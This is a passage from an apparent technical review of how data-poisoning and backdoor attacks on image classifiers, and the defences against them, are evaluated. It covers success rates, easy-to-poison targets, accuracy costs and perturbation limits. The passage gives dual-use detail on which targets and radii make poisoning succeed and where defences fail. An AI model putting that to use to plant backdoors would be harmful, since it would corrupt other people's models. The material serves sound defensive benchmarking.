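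The appropriate measure depends on the harm. Any wrong reading of a stop sign may cause a crash, whereas someone sending phishing emails needs the filter to return one specific label. Souri and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, count a targeted attack as successful only if the model returns the intended label. Counting every error gives a higher ASR for the same model, and some of those errors may come from the trigger covering the object or from damage the defence did to the model.

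The attacker's choice of target label also affects the attack success rate. In the multiplication task, BadNets succeeded 99.9% of the time against the model with logical rules when the attacker's label was 0, and never when it was 13. No two single digits multiply to 13, so the rules make that answer impossible. A researcher who tested only 13 would conclude that the rules stop the attack completely.

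### How much an average can hide

In a targeted test, the success rate depends on the choice of picture as well as the choice of label. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports an early experiment that used poisoned frog pictures against 20 photographs of planes. Success rates varied widely between the photographs, although the two classes stayed the same. The paper concludes that the particular picture matters more than the pair of classes.

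Xu and colleagues measured this variation on a larger scale. They attacked each of the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set with all nine wrong labels, giving 900 target-label pairs. They used gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, with a poison share of 1% and eight runs per pair.

The mean ASR was 78.94%, but this average describes few of the 900 pairs well, because most targets were either easy to attack or fairly resistant. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the pairs and in at most three runs for 17.44%. The remaining 215 pairs fell in between.

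The mean is also about three times the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues found for the same attack in their CIFAR-10 benchmark. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network's architecture and attacked only planes, while the benchmark averaged over three architectures and random classes. The lesson about variation between targets holds whatever the average is.

### Predicting which targets are easy

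Running thousands of attacks to find the vulnerable pictures is expensive. Xu and colleagues propose a score that requires only clean training. Their idea is that a picture whose label keeps changing while a network learns lies close to a boundary between classes, so a few poisons can push it across. They call the score ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), because it averages over the course of training as well as over different random starts:

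EPA = (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

Here M is the number of networks, N is the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and fₘ,ₙ(x) is the label that network m gives to picture x after epoch n. The term in brackets is 1 if that label matches the true label y and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, 100 networks were trained for 40 epochs, so each picture's score comes from 4,000 checks. One car had the right label in 99.88% of the checks, and attacks on it succeeded 22.22% of the time. Another car had the right label in 2.75% of the checks, and attacks on it succeeded 98.61% of the time.

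The test of the EPA score used the 50 pictures with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. Each of these 1,000 pictures was attacked with every combination of nine wrong labels and eight random starts, for 72,000 runs in total. For planes, the attack success rate was 47.28% in the high-EPA group and 93.83% in the low-EPA group.

Some of these pictures need no attack, because a clean network already gives them the attacker's label. When Xu and colleagues compared the nine wrong labels, they removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs for this reason. One network could account for at most 1,000 such pairs, one for each picture, so they must have used the predictions of several. They do not mention removing these pairs from the comparison between high and low EPA, but doing so would change little. Even if one in nine attempts on the low-EPA planes would have succeeded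 without poisoning, the ASR on the others would still be 93.1%.

A more serious problem is that clean networks already mislabel many low-EPA pictures, such as the car with the score of 2.75%. An attack that swaps one wrong label for another does the network's owner little extra harm. The transfer-learning experiment avoids this problem by including only pictures that every clean network labelled correctly at the end of training. Even there, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones, and Feature Collision on 1.2% and 28.4%, so the clean networks' errors don't fully explain the gap.

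The finished network's confidence is no substitute for EPA. In a test of an attack meant to make the network classify planes as birds, one group of pictures had an average EPA of 0.996 and another 0.925, though the finished network was over 99.8% confident on average about both. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on the first group and 90.5% on the second.

EPA cannot show which wrong label is easiest to induce. For ships, the average ASR ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore add a "poisoning distance", the size of the smallest single training step towards the wrong label that makes a clean network assign that label to the target. They also compute a lower bound on the poison share needed to produce the network that this step gives. Each measure correctly separated the easiest label from the hardest in eight of the ten classes.

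The advantage of an easy target also depends on how many poisons the attacker can use. The table shows results for dogs, a class that is generally easy to attack.

| Poison share | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, high-EPA dogs | 96.3% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 58.8% | 26.3% |
| ASR, low-EPA dogs | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 66.2% |

At a poison share of 1%, almost every attack succeeds and EPA makes little difference. At 0.1%, the low-EPA dogs are two and a half times as vulnerable as the others. In a separate experiment with ten targets in each group, the attacker needed fifty times as many poisons to do about as well against the harder, high-EPA targets. A 5% share gave an ASR of 72.5% on those targets, and a 0.1% share gave 70.0% on low-EPA targets.

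### Where the score fails

Comparing only the top and bottom of a ranking makes a score look more useful than it is for the pictures in between. Xu and colleagues also drew 200 pictures of planes at random and measured the correlation between EPA and ASR, where −1 would mean that ASR falls along a straight line as EPA rises, and 0 that there is no linear relation. The correlation was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching, where EPA therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in success between pictures. The paper treats both results as support for the score, but the relation for gradient matching is too weak to rank ordinary pictures. This may be partly because so many attacks succeed every time at a poison share of 1%, which leaves little variation to predict.

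On TinyImageNet, low-EPA targets should have been the easiest to attack, but they were the hardest in three of the four combinations of attack and label. For one wrong label, for example, gradient matching succeeded on 25.0% of low-EPA targets, 84.4% of middle ones and 65.6% of high-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks learn too little from 500 training pictures per class for their changing predictions to be informative. Researchers working on a new dataset should check the score against real attacks before relying on it.

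### Hard targets test attacks, easy targets test defences

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators rank the test set by EPA and report the ASR on the pictures that are hardest to poison, which they describe as a worst-case evaluation. This is the worst case for the attacker, and anyone who claims to have a powerful attack should show that it works on these pictures. A defence faces its worst case when the target is easy to poison, so testing it only on hard targets would make it look more effective than it is.

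For example, suppose a filter catches half of the poisons and lowers the poison share from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the remaining poisons work as well as a set made for a 0.25% share, the ASR on high-EPA dogs falls from 73.8% to 58.8%, and the filter appears to help. On low-EPA dogs it falls only from 96.3% to 95.0%, which is hardly any protection.

Xu and colleagues also argue that an attack which succeeds only on easy targets does not reflect the real threat. This is true if the attacker needs one particular picture misclassified, such as a photograph of a certain person, but not if the attacker wants to get any one of a thousand banned pictures past a filter and can pick the easiest. The paper's own advice to defenders fits the second case, since it recommends extra protection for low-EPA pictures, such as manual inspection or a certified defence.

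### The case for random targets

Random targets remain the best basis for a headline figure. An owner who has no reason to expect an attack on one picture rather than another needs to know the average over such targets. A researcher who fixes the random draw in advance also cannot drop the targets that spoil the result. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates depend heavily on the pair of classes and change dramatically when the pairs are random, so hand-picking pairs can make results look much better or worse. Choosing targets by EPA gives researchers back some of this freedom, because they have to decide which score to use and how many pictures count as easy.

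The ASR on a random sample of targets does not show how the risk is spread among them. Suppose two defences both leave an ASR of 20% on 100 random targets. With the first, every target has a 20% chance of being misclassified as the attacker wants. With the second, the attack always succeeds on 20 targets and never succeeds on the other 80. An attacker who can choose a target and find out which are weak will always beat the second defence. Distinguishing the two defences requires several runs per target, although repeated runs on one target are not independent evidence about other targets.

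A researcher can therefore report the average over random targets and the results for each target, then test the defence separately on easy targets. Where EPA is unreliable, the researcher can find easy targets by attacking the undefended model. The undefended rate on those targets should then come from fresh training runs, because some will have looked easy only by luck, and reusing the original runs would make the defence seem better than it is.

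## Clean accuracy: what the defence costs

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is easy to achieve. If the attacker's target label is "cat", a model that labels every picture "dog" has an ASR of 0%, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. Readers cannot tell this model from a well-defended one by ASR alone.

Clean accuracy alone is just as misleading. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested a backdoor on three simple classifiers: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square, and the poison share was 5%, 10% or 20%. On MNIST, the ASR was at least 98.56% in all nine combinations of classifier and poison share, while clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points and rose slightly in three of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset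 of clothing pictures, the lowest ASR was 96.67% and the largest loss of accuracy was 3.30 points.

Many papers nevertheless omit either the ASR or clean accuracy. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report the ASR and about 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%. Omitting clean accuracy is not always a fault, because a defence that only inspects a finished model leaves its accuracy unchanged. The natural measure for such a defence is how often its verdict is right.

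A defence that screens inputs can also reduce clean accuracy by rejecting clean pictures. Suppose a screen rejects 5% of clean pictures and the model labels 95% of the rest correctly. The share of clean pictures that get a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. A paper that reports accuracy only on the accepted pictures leaves out this loss.

### Three separate losses

The invented table in the first section contains three different losses of accuracy: 0.2 points from the attack alone, 1.5 points from the defence without an attack, and 2.8 points from the defence under attack. A paper that reports a single "accuracy drop" should make clear which of these the figure measures.

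Some backdoor attacks considerably reduce accuracy, although they are supposed to leave it almost unchanged. When Abad and colleagues trained VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 without a defence, its accuracy was 72.44% on clean data but averaged 54.42% under the Blended attack, which overlays a faint second image as the trigger. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop. The vision transformer lost at most half a percentage point under any of the five attacks.

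When an attack greatly reduces accuracy, a defence can look better than it is if it is compared only with the attacked model. If a defence raised the VGG-19 network's accuracy to 60%, it would be almost six points above the attacked model but still twelve points below the clean one.

The accuracy lost to a defence can also depend on whether there is an attack, so testing the defence only without one can miss the loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 79.9% on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, the same as undefended models, but 17.9% when 20% of the data was poisoned. On ImageNet-1K, its accuracy fell from 69.7% without an attack to 0.2% with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

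Each of these losses is measured against a baseline, so an error in the baseline makes the loss wrong too. The undefended ResNet-18 network on ImageNet-1K scored 57.72% without an attack but between 63.77% and 65.15% under the five attacks. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the network by six points, so something probably went wrong in the clean run. A defence compared with that run would appear to lose less accuracy than it does.

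### Low success rates from ruined models

The table below shows results for five of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures. BadExpert screens inputs for triggers. NAD retrains the model, guided by a copy tuned on clean data. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Metasift searches the training data for a clean subset. AIBD uses the similarity between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model.

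| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Sorted by ASR alone, AIBD wins easily. Its models, however, are right about 3% of the time, when always giving the same answer would achieve 1%. They lose almost all their accuracy even when the data contains no poison. (BadExpert's accuracy is above the undefended average of 79.9%, probably because the averages leave out failed runs.)

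Ruining a model's accuracy does not guarantee a low ASR. On ImageNet-1K, NAD's accuracy was 0.1% at every poison share, which is the accuracy of a model that gives every picture the same label when there are 1,000 equally common classes. Its average ASR was 42.9% at one poison share and 50.0% at all the others, including zero. These figures are what one would expect if each model gave a single label to every picture. A model's ASR would then be 100% if that label was the attacker's and 0% otherwise, and three models out of seven at 100% would give an average of 42.9%.

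Metasift worked well on ImageNet-1K, where it kept accuracy at about 71%, roughly the undefended level, with an ASR of at most 1.4%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several of the defences can do. A developer who tuned AIBD for CIFAR-100 might get a working model. Still, the experiments show that a defence applied unchanged to a new dataset can fail badly, and that the failure may not show up in the ASR.

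### Plots and accuracy allowances

A plot is the simplest way to present the two numbers together. Wu and colleagues put ASR on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best results for a defender are at the top left. In their plots for one convolutional network at a poison share of 5%, most points have nearly the same clean accuracy. They conclude that most defences can deal with the backdoor without losing much accuracy. These results are more favourable than the CIFAR-100 results above, which average over four architectures and a different selection of defences.

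Some defences are easy to compare on a plot. In the CIFAR-100 table, Trap and Replace has both higher accuracy and a lower ASR than Metasift, so it is the better choice there. Choosing between NAD and Trap and Replace is harder. With 1% poison, Trap and Replace has an ASR 15 points lower than NAD's, but its accuracy is also 9 points lower, and the plot doesn't show whether the lower ASR is worth the lost accuracy.

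A researcher can make the trade-off between accuracy and ASR explicit by setting an allowance for how much accuracy a defence may lose when there is no attack, excluding any defence that loses more, and ranking the rest by ASR. With an allowance of 15 points, only BadExpert and NAD remain from the table, and NAD has the lower ASR, at 33.2%. With an allowance of 25 points, Trap and Replace also qualifies, since it loses 24.6 points, and it has the lowest ASR, at 18.1%. The researcher should fix the allowance before seeing the results because it can change which defence ranks first.

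Many defences have a setting that controls how aggressive they are. To choose it fairly, the researcher can set an allowance for lost clean accuracy and give each defence the most aggressive setting that stays within it on a separate set of clean pictures. The ASRs are then directly comparable, because every defence was allowed the same loss of accuracy.

### Single scores

A defence can lower the ASR without restoring correct predictions, since a triggered picture of a dog may now get the label "truck" instead of the attacker's "cat". Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. The ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered inputs that get some other wrong label.

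On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the two numbers add up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defence. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, many pairs fall well short of that. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which makes the right label harder to recover. Part of the reason is that the models are less accurate even without an attack. Their network scored 57.81% on TinyImageNet with no attack, so it was unlikely to label much more than that share of the triggered pictures correctly.

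Their benchmark also includes two scores that combine accuracy with the effect on the backdoor. Write A for clean accuracy, S for the ASR and R for robust accuracy, all as fractions. The subscript "bd" means the backdoored model without a defence, and "def" means the same model with one. The defence effectiveness rating (DER) is

DER = [max(0, S_bd − S_def) − max(0, A_bd − A_def) + 1] / 2

and the robust improvement rate (RIR) replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

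RIR = [max(0, R_def − R_bd) − max(0, A_bd − A_def) + 1] / 2

Both run from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

For the invented defence, ASR falls by 0.84 and accuracy under attack by 0.028, so DER = (0.84 − 0.028 + 1) / 2 = 0.906. Suppose a second defence ruins the model, so that it predicts "dog" for every input. ASR then falls by 0.96 and accuracy by 0.838, so DER = (0.96 − 0.838 + 1) / 2 = 0.561.

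The ruined model therefore scores better than no defence. This mistake does not occur with the RIR. The table assumes robust accuracy of 3% for the undefended model and 76% for the working defence. The ruined model's robust accuracy is 11.1%, because it gets only the 1,000 dogs right among the 9,000 triggered pictures that are not cats.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
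|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 93.8% | 96% | 3% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Working defence | 91.0% | 12% | 76% | 0.906 | 0.851 |
| Always answers "dog" | 10.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 0.561 | 0.122 |

The DER gives ruined models even higher scores on harder datasets, where there is less accuracy to lose. For BadNets against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues report 68.52% clean accuracy and an ASR of 97.41% without a defence. A model that always gave one harmless label would have 1% accuracy and a DER of 0.649. A defence that kept accuracy intact and lowered the ASR to 67.5% would get the same score, even though the model would still be usable.

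Both scores also give a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR or robust accuracy, which few users would accept. Because negative changes count as zero, a defence that raises the ASR gets the same DER as one that leaves it unchanged. Neither formula includes accuracy without an attack. Wu and colleagues compare defences overall in a chart of DER values, so anyone choosing from it should also look up the accuracies.

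### Scoring defences against indiscriminate attacks

For an indiscriminate attack, test accuracy measures the attack as well as the defence. A single training run is a poor way to measure a small change in accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* flipped the labels of randomly chosen training pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the random forest lost 0.70 points of accuracy with 5% of labels flipped, 0.60 with 10% and 0.20 with 20%. It is hard to see why more wrong labels would do less harm. The test set had 2,000 pictures, so these losses differ by at most ten pictures, and each comes from one run with a fixed random seed. Researchers should train several models for each combination of settings, with new random choices each time, and compare the averages. The number of runs needed depends on how much accuracy varies between them.

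The size of the effect is also easy to misread. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.12% to 28.12% and calls this a drop of over 70%. The drop is 67 percentage points, or 70.4% of the original accuracy. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a reader comparing papers needs to know which one each paper uses.

Attacks of this strength usually alter every training picture slightly and leave the labels alone. Researchers call the altered pictures "unlearnable examples" because they are usually meant to stop companies from training on people's pictures without permission. The "attacker" may therefore be a photographer and the "defender" a company that wants to use the pictures anyway, but the measurements are the same whichever side one favours.

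The alterations give the network a shortcut, a faint pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is missing from ordinary pictures. Accuracy on those pictures can even fall below random guessing. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) explains that its altered pictures contain real features of a class other than the one on their label, so the network learns to associate those features with the wrong label.

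*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of defences against nine such attacks on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 network scored 94.32% on clean data. The table gives its average and lowest accuracy across the nine attacks when all the training pictures were poisoned.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 6.27% |
| Convert pictures to greyscale | 59.4% | 11.01% |
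| Adversarial training | 71.7% | 14.95% |
| JPEG compression | 81.2% | 68.72% |
| AVATAR (add noise, then restore the picture with an image generator) | 81.3% | 66.16% |
| UEraser-Max (train on the worst of several random distortions) | 88.2% | 77.99% |

A defence's lowest accuracy across attacks matters because the attacker chooses the attack. Greyscale conversion raises accuracy from 20.78% to 92.03% against error-minimising noise, but achieves only 11.01% against targeted adversarial poisoning. Adversarial training alters the pictures during training in the way that most confuses the network, so that the network learns to ignore small changes. It kept accuracy at 69.70% or higher against eight attacks but failed against the ninth, which changes a single pixel drastically.

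One way to score a defence is by the share of the lost accuracy it recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy with attack and defence − accuracy with attack alone) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with attack alone)

For JPEG compression against error-minimising noise, this is (80.72 − 20.78) / (94.32 − 20.78) = 81.5%. The other 18.5% may be missing because some of the poison survived the compression, or because the compression removed detail that the network needs. Qin and colleagues compressed the pictures heavily, so the second explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a model on compressed clean pictures.

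*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) tests adversarial training on clean data as well as poisoned data. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.45% with ordinary training and 85.10% with adversarial training that allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The TUE attack reduced these figures to 11.25% and 84.10%. The adversarially trained network therefore ended more than ten points below the clean baseline, but the attack caused only one point of that loss and the defence caused the rest. With changes limited to 2/255, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and accuracy against TUE was 91.70%. The milder defence was clearly better here, although it may not be enough against attacks designed to withstand adversarial training.

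Newer attacks have changed the ranking of defences. The same paper introduces an attack, MI-UE, against which UEraser reached only 67.14%, compared with 92.60% against TUE. Orthogonal projection fell from 85.28% to 19.29%. Compression and AVATAR held up better, at 81.35% and 86.18%. The paper concludes that the best current defences remain hard to get past. Its results support that, and also show that the 2023 averages are a poor guide to which defence is best now.

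If only part of the data is poisoned, the comparison needs one more model, trained on the clean part alone. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports an attack on 80% of CIFAR-10 that left accuracy at 87.6% with no defence, because the network still learned from the remaining 10,000 clean images. A defence could add at most the accuracy to be gained from the other 40,000. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) compares training on the mixed data with training on the clean part alone, and finds that adding the poisoned images usually improves accuracy only slightly. A defence that only discarded every poisoned image would gain very little in such a case.

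### Losses concentrated in one class

Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide the complete loss of one. On CIFAR-100, a Narcissus attack can poison at most 1% of the training set, at which point it has altered every picture of one class. A filter that removed exactly the poisoned pictures would then remove the whole class. The model could not learn to recognise that class, yet overall accuracy would fall by at most about one percentage point.

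Some papers report macro-F1 to guard against this. A class's F1 score combines the share of its pictures that the model finds with the share of pictures given its label that belong to it. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes, counting each class equally. In the label-flipping experiments of *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, accuracy and macro-F1 fell together, by 7.05 and 7.16 points in the worst case on MNIST. The paper infers that the damage was spread broadly over the classes.

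That inference is weak because accuracy already gives each class about equal weight when the classes are about equally common in the test set, as they are in MNIST. Even if the whole loss had been in one digit out of ten, accuracy and macro-F1 would have fallen by roughly the same amount. Macro-F1 is more informative when some classes are rare. For balanced data, researchers need to report the accuracy for each class, or at least for the worst one. The confusion matrix in the toolkit of Wu and colleagues, which counts how often the model gives each label to each class, provides these accuracies and also shows which wrong labels the model gives.

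### How much loss is acceptable

The same loss in percentage points can be trivial or serious, depending on the starting accuracy. The network that Wu and colleagues used scores 98.11% on German traffic signs and 57.81% on TinyImageNet. Losing 1.5 points would raise the number of errors by 79% on the traffic signs and by less than 4% on TinyImageNet. The permitted loss for a very accurate model should therefore be much smaller, or be stated as a permitted increase in errors.

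The likelihood of an attack matters too. Suppose the invented defence is used on a model that will process a million ordinary pictures. There is a 1% chance that the training data contains a backdoor, which the attacker would use on 1,000 pictures. The defence lowers the ASR by 84 points, so it would prevent 840 successful attacks if there is a backdoor, or 8.4 on average given the 1% chance.

The number of extra errors on ordinary pictures is far more certain. The defence causes 15,000 without a backdoor and 28,000 with one, so the average is 0.99 × 15,000 + 0.01 × 28,000 = 15,130. Dividing by 8.4 gives about 1,800, so the defence is worthwhile only if one error chosen by the attacker does more than 1,800 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That would be an unreasonable assumption for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be reasonable for a system that controls entry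 to a building, where an ordinary error makes someone try again and a successful attack lets in an intruder.

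## Perturbation size: how much each poisoned example may change

Both the attack success rate and clean accuracy depend on how much the attacker may change each poisoned example. A defence that stops small changes may fail against larger ones. For images, researchers limit the distance between the original and the poisoned version, and they measure that distance in several ways.

### Measuring the change to a picture

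A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ distance ("L-infinity") between an original x and a poisoned version x′ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which combines all the changes:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The perturbation radius ε limits the ℓ∞ distance. At ε = 8/255, each value may move by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ2 distance this allows is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, reached when all 3,072 values move by the full amount.

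An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 permits some changes that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out. Turning one black pixel white changes its three colour values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is √3 ≈ 1.73, just inside the limit, but the ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the limit. An ℓ∞ limit therefore forces the attacker to spread faint changes over the picture, while an ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels.

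A third measure, ℓ0, counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes, so it suits trigger patches. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses ε = 16 both for a change of 16 levels per value and for a patch of 16 pixels, so readers need to check which measure a paper means.

### Keeping poisons within the limit

An attacker makes poisons in many small steps, each of which adjusts the pixels to make the attack more effective. After each step, the software moves any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is called projection:

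x′ᵢ ← min( xᵢ + ε, max( xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ ) )

Suppose a pixel value was 120 in the original image and a step takes it to 131. At ε = 8/255, projection sets it to 128. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so one that started at 3 can only range from 0 to 11. The next step starts from the projected image, so the attack optimises the poison within the limit. Shrinking the changes only at the end could undo much of the poison's effect. With an ℓ2 limit r, projection multiplies all the changes by r / ‖x′ − x‖₂ whenever the distance ‖x′ − x‖₂ exceeds r.

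The original version of Feature Collision uses a penalty instead of a limit. It minimises

‖f(x′) − f(t)‖₂² + β ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where t is the target picture, f gives the network's internal representation of a picture, and β sets the price of altering the poison. There is no maximum, so the attack accepts a large alteration if it brings the two representations close enough together. Schwarzschild and colleagues print an example in which Feature Collision has made a picture of a cat unrecognisable, although the paper that introduced the attack calls it clean-label.

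### Four attacks at 8/255

In their 2021 benchmark paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran four attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then repeated them with a perturbation radius of 8/255. Each figure comes from 100 trials without a defence.

| Attack | Original limit | ASR, original limit | ASR at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | ℓ2 penalty, no maximum | 92% | 7% |
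| Convex Polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 (disputed) | 69% | 59% |

The drop for Feature Collision could reflect either or both of two changes: a hard limit replaced the penalty, and the alterations became smaller. The hard limit alone probably doesn't explain it. Geiping and colleagues made the same switch in their 2021 paper but allowed changes of up to 16/255. They found that enforcing the limit by projection was at least as effective as the penalty, and their version succeeded in all 20 trials against an undefended network. However, they retrained only the network's last layer, while the benchmark continued training the whole network, so the comparison is indirect.

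Convex Polytope lost little even though its radius fell by more than two thirds, while the clean-label backdoor lost 76 points when its radius was halved. The type of training may explain part of this difference. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) looked for the smallest set of poisons that still made an attack work. Witches' Brew needed only 8% of its poisons when the network was trained from scratch, while Bullseye Polytope needed about 90% of its poisons in transfer learning. According to the paper, a poison used against training from scratch must imitate the target's effect on the whole network, which few base images allow within the radius. In transfer learning, the poison only has to imitate the effect on the last layer, which is much easier.

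The results fit that explanation, because in this test Convex Polytope attacks a last layer and the clean-label backdoor attacks a network trained from scratch. The backdoor may also have done worse because the benchmark applies the ℓ∞ limit to the trigger patch in the poisoned pictures, so a smaller radius makes the trigger fainter in training.

The result for the hidden-trigger backdoor is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The experiment description gives the original radius as 16/255. According to the appendix, the original test already used 8/255, so the result at that radius is unchanged, but the table beside this statement shows a fall of 10 points. If the original radius was 8/255, the same experiment gave 69% once and 59% another time, which can happen by chance with 100 trials. Another table in the appendix uses 59% as the original result. The data therefore do not establish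 that a smaller radius weakened this attack, and even the 8-point fall for Convex Polytope could be chance.

### Reading success rates across radii

A test at one radius gives one point on the curve of ASR against ε. To draw the curve, a researcher makes new poisons at each of several radii and plots the ASR with and without the defence. The numbers below are invented.

| ε (out of 255) | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
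|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 8 | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| 16 | 75% | 14% | 30% |
| 32 | 95% | 25% | 75% |

At ε = 0, clean-label poisons are unaltered pictures with correct labels, so every curve should start at the no-attack baseline. The vertical gap between the undefended curve and a defence's curve shows how many percentage points the defence removes from the attack success rate at that radius. At 8/255, defence B removes 24 points and defence A removes 21, so a paper that tested only this radius would rank B first. At 16/255, A removes 61 points and B only 45.

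The horizontal gap shows how much further the attacker must alter the poisons to reach the same success rate. Without a defence, the attacker reaches 30% at a radius of 8/255. Defence B doubles the radius needed to 16/255, and also doubles the radius needed to reach 75%. B therefore makes the attacker use more visible changes but does not stop the attack. A test at 4/255 would not reveal this, since even the undefended rate there is only 6%.

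The curve also helps reveal a faulty experiment. Every poison allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so an attacker who searches well cannot do worse at the larger radius. If the measured ASR falls as the radius grows, by more than chance would explain, the search for poisons has probably failed. With no limit, the poisons could be copies of the target picture with the attacker's label, which an ordinary network would usually learn. If ASR against a defence stays at zero even then, the paper should show whether the defence caught the poisons or the attack was broken.

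The defended and undefended curves need the same training recipe. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the ASR of Witches' Brew at 8/255 was 25% when the undefended network trained for 40 epochs and 45% when it trained for 200. A researcher who compared a defended network trained for 40 epochs with an undefended one trained for 200 would wrongly attribute to the defence a 20-point improvement that came from the shorter training.

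Results from Souri and colleagues show how the undefended ASR changes with the radius. Their attack uses an image generator to create new base images that are already close to being good poisons, then alters them with an existing method, such as Witches' Brew or Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that keeps its trigger out of the training images. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons.

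| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Witches' Brew with generated base images | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Sleeper Agent | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.1% |
| Sleeper Agent with generated base images | 12.9% | 25.6% | 47.7% |

With so few poisons, any defence would look perfect against Witches' Brew at 8/255 or 12/255. Using generated base images makes 12/255 a meaningful test. Souri and colleagues tested defences only at 16/255, where the best of three lowered the targeted attack's success rate from 70% to 40%. Their results therefore do not show the radius at which the attack starts to succeed against each defence.

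### Defences tested at more than one radius

Geiping and colleagues' 2021 defence, adversarial poisoning, trains the network on attacks the defender makes. At each training step, the software splits a batch of pictures into pretend poisons and pretend targets. It alters the pretend poisons so that training on them would make the network mislabel the targets, then trains the network on the whole batch with the correct labels. The network gradually becomes less sensitive to such alterations.

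They set the attacker's radius at 16/255 in most tests, reasoning that any defence can stop an attack that barely works. Against Witches' Brew at that radius, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 0% over 20 trials, and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. This avoids testing the defence against a weak attack, but the result still covers only one radius.

The same paper does vary the defender's radius for ordinary adversarial training, in a transfer-learning test against the Bullseye Polytope attack at 16/255. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 92.0%. Training against changes of up to 8/255 lowered the ASR to 5% and accuracy to 77.8%. Training against changes of up to 16/255 also gave an ASR of 5%, but lowered accuracy to 59.0%.

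The attack in this test may have been too easy to stop with the smaller radius, so the larger one may be more worthwhile than it seems here. Geiping and colleagues report that an attacker can overcome adversarial training at small radii by simulating the defender's noise while making the poisons. This helps only if the attacker's radius is larger than the defender's. Tests of such a defence should therefore include attacks with a larger radius than the one it trains against.

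*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) varies the attacker's perturbation radius. Its defence relies on poisons needing precise pixel values and failing when those values change. Early in training, it finds the largest change to each picture, up to 16/255, that hardly affects the network's prediction, and adds this change to the picture. It then adds fresh random noise each time the network trains on the picture.

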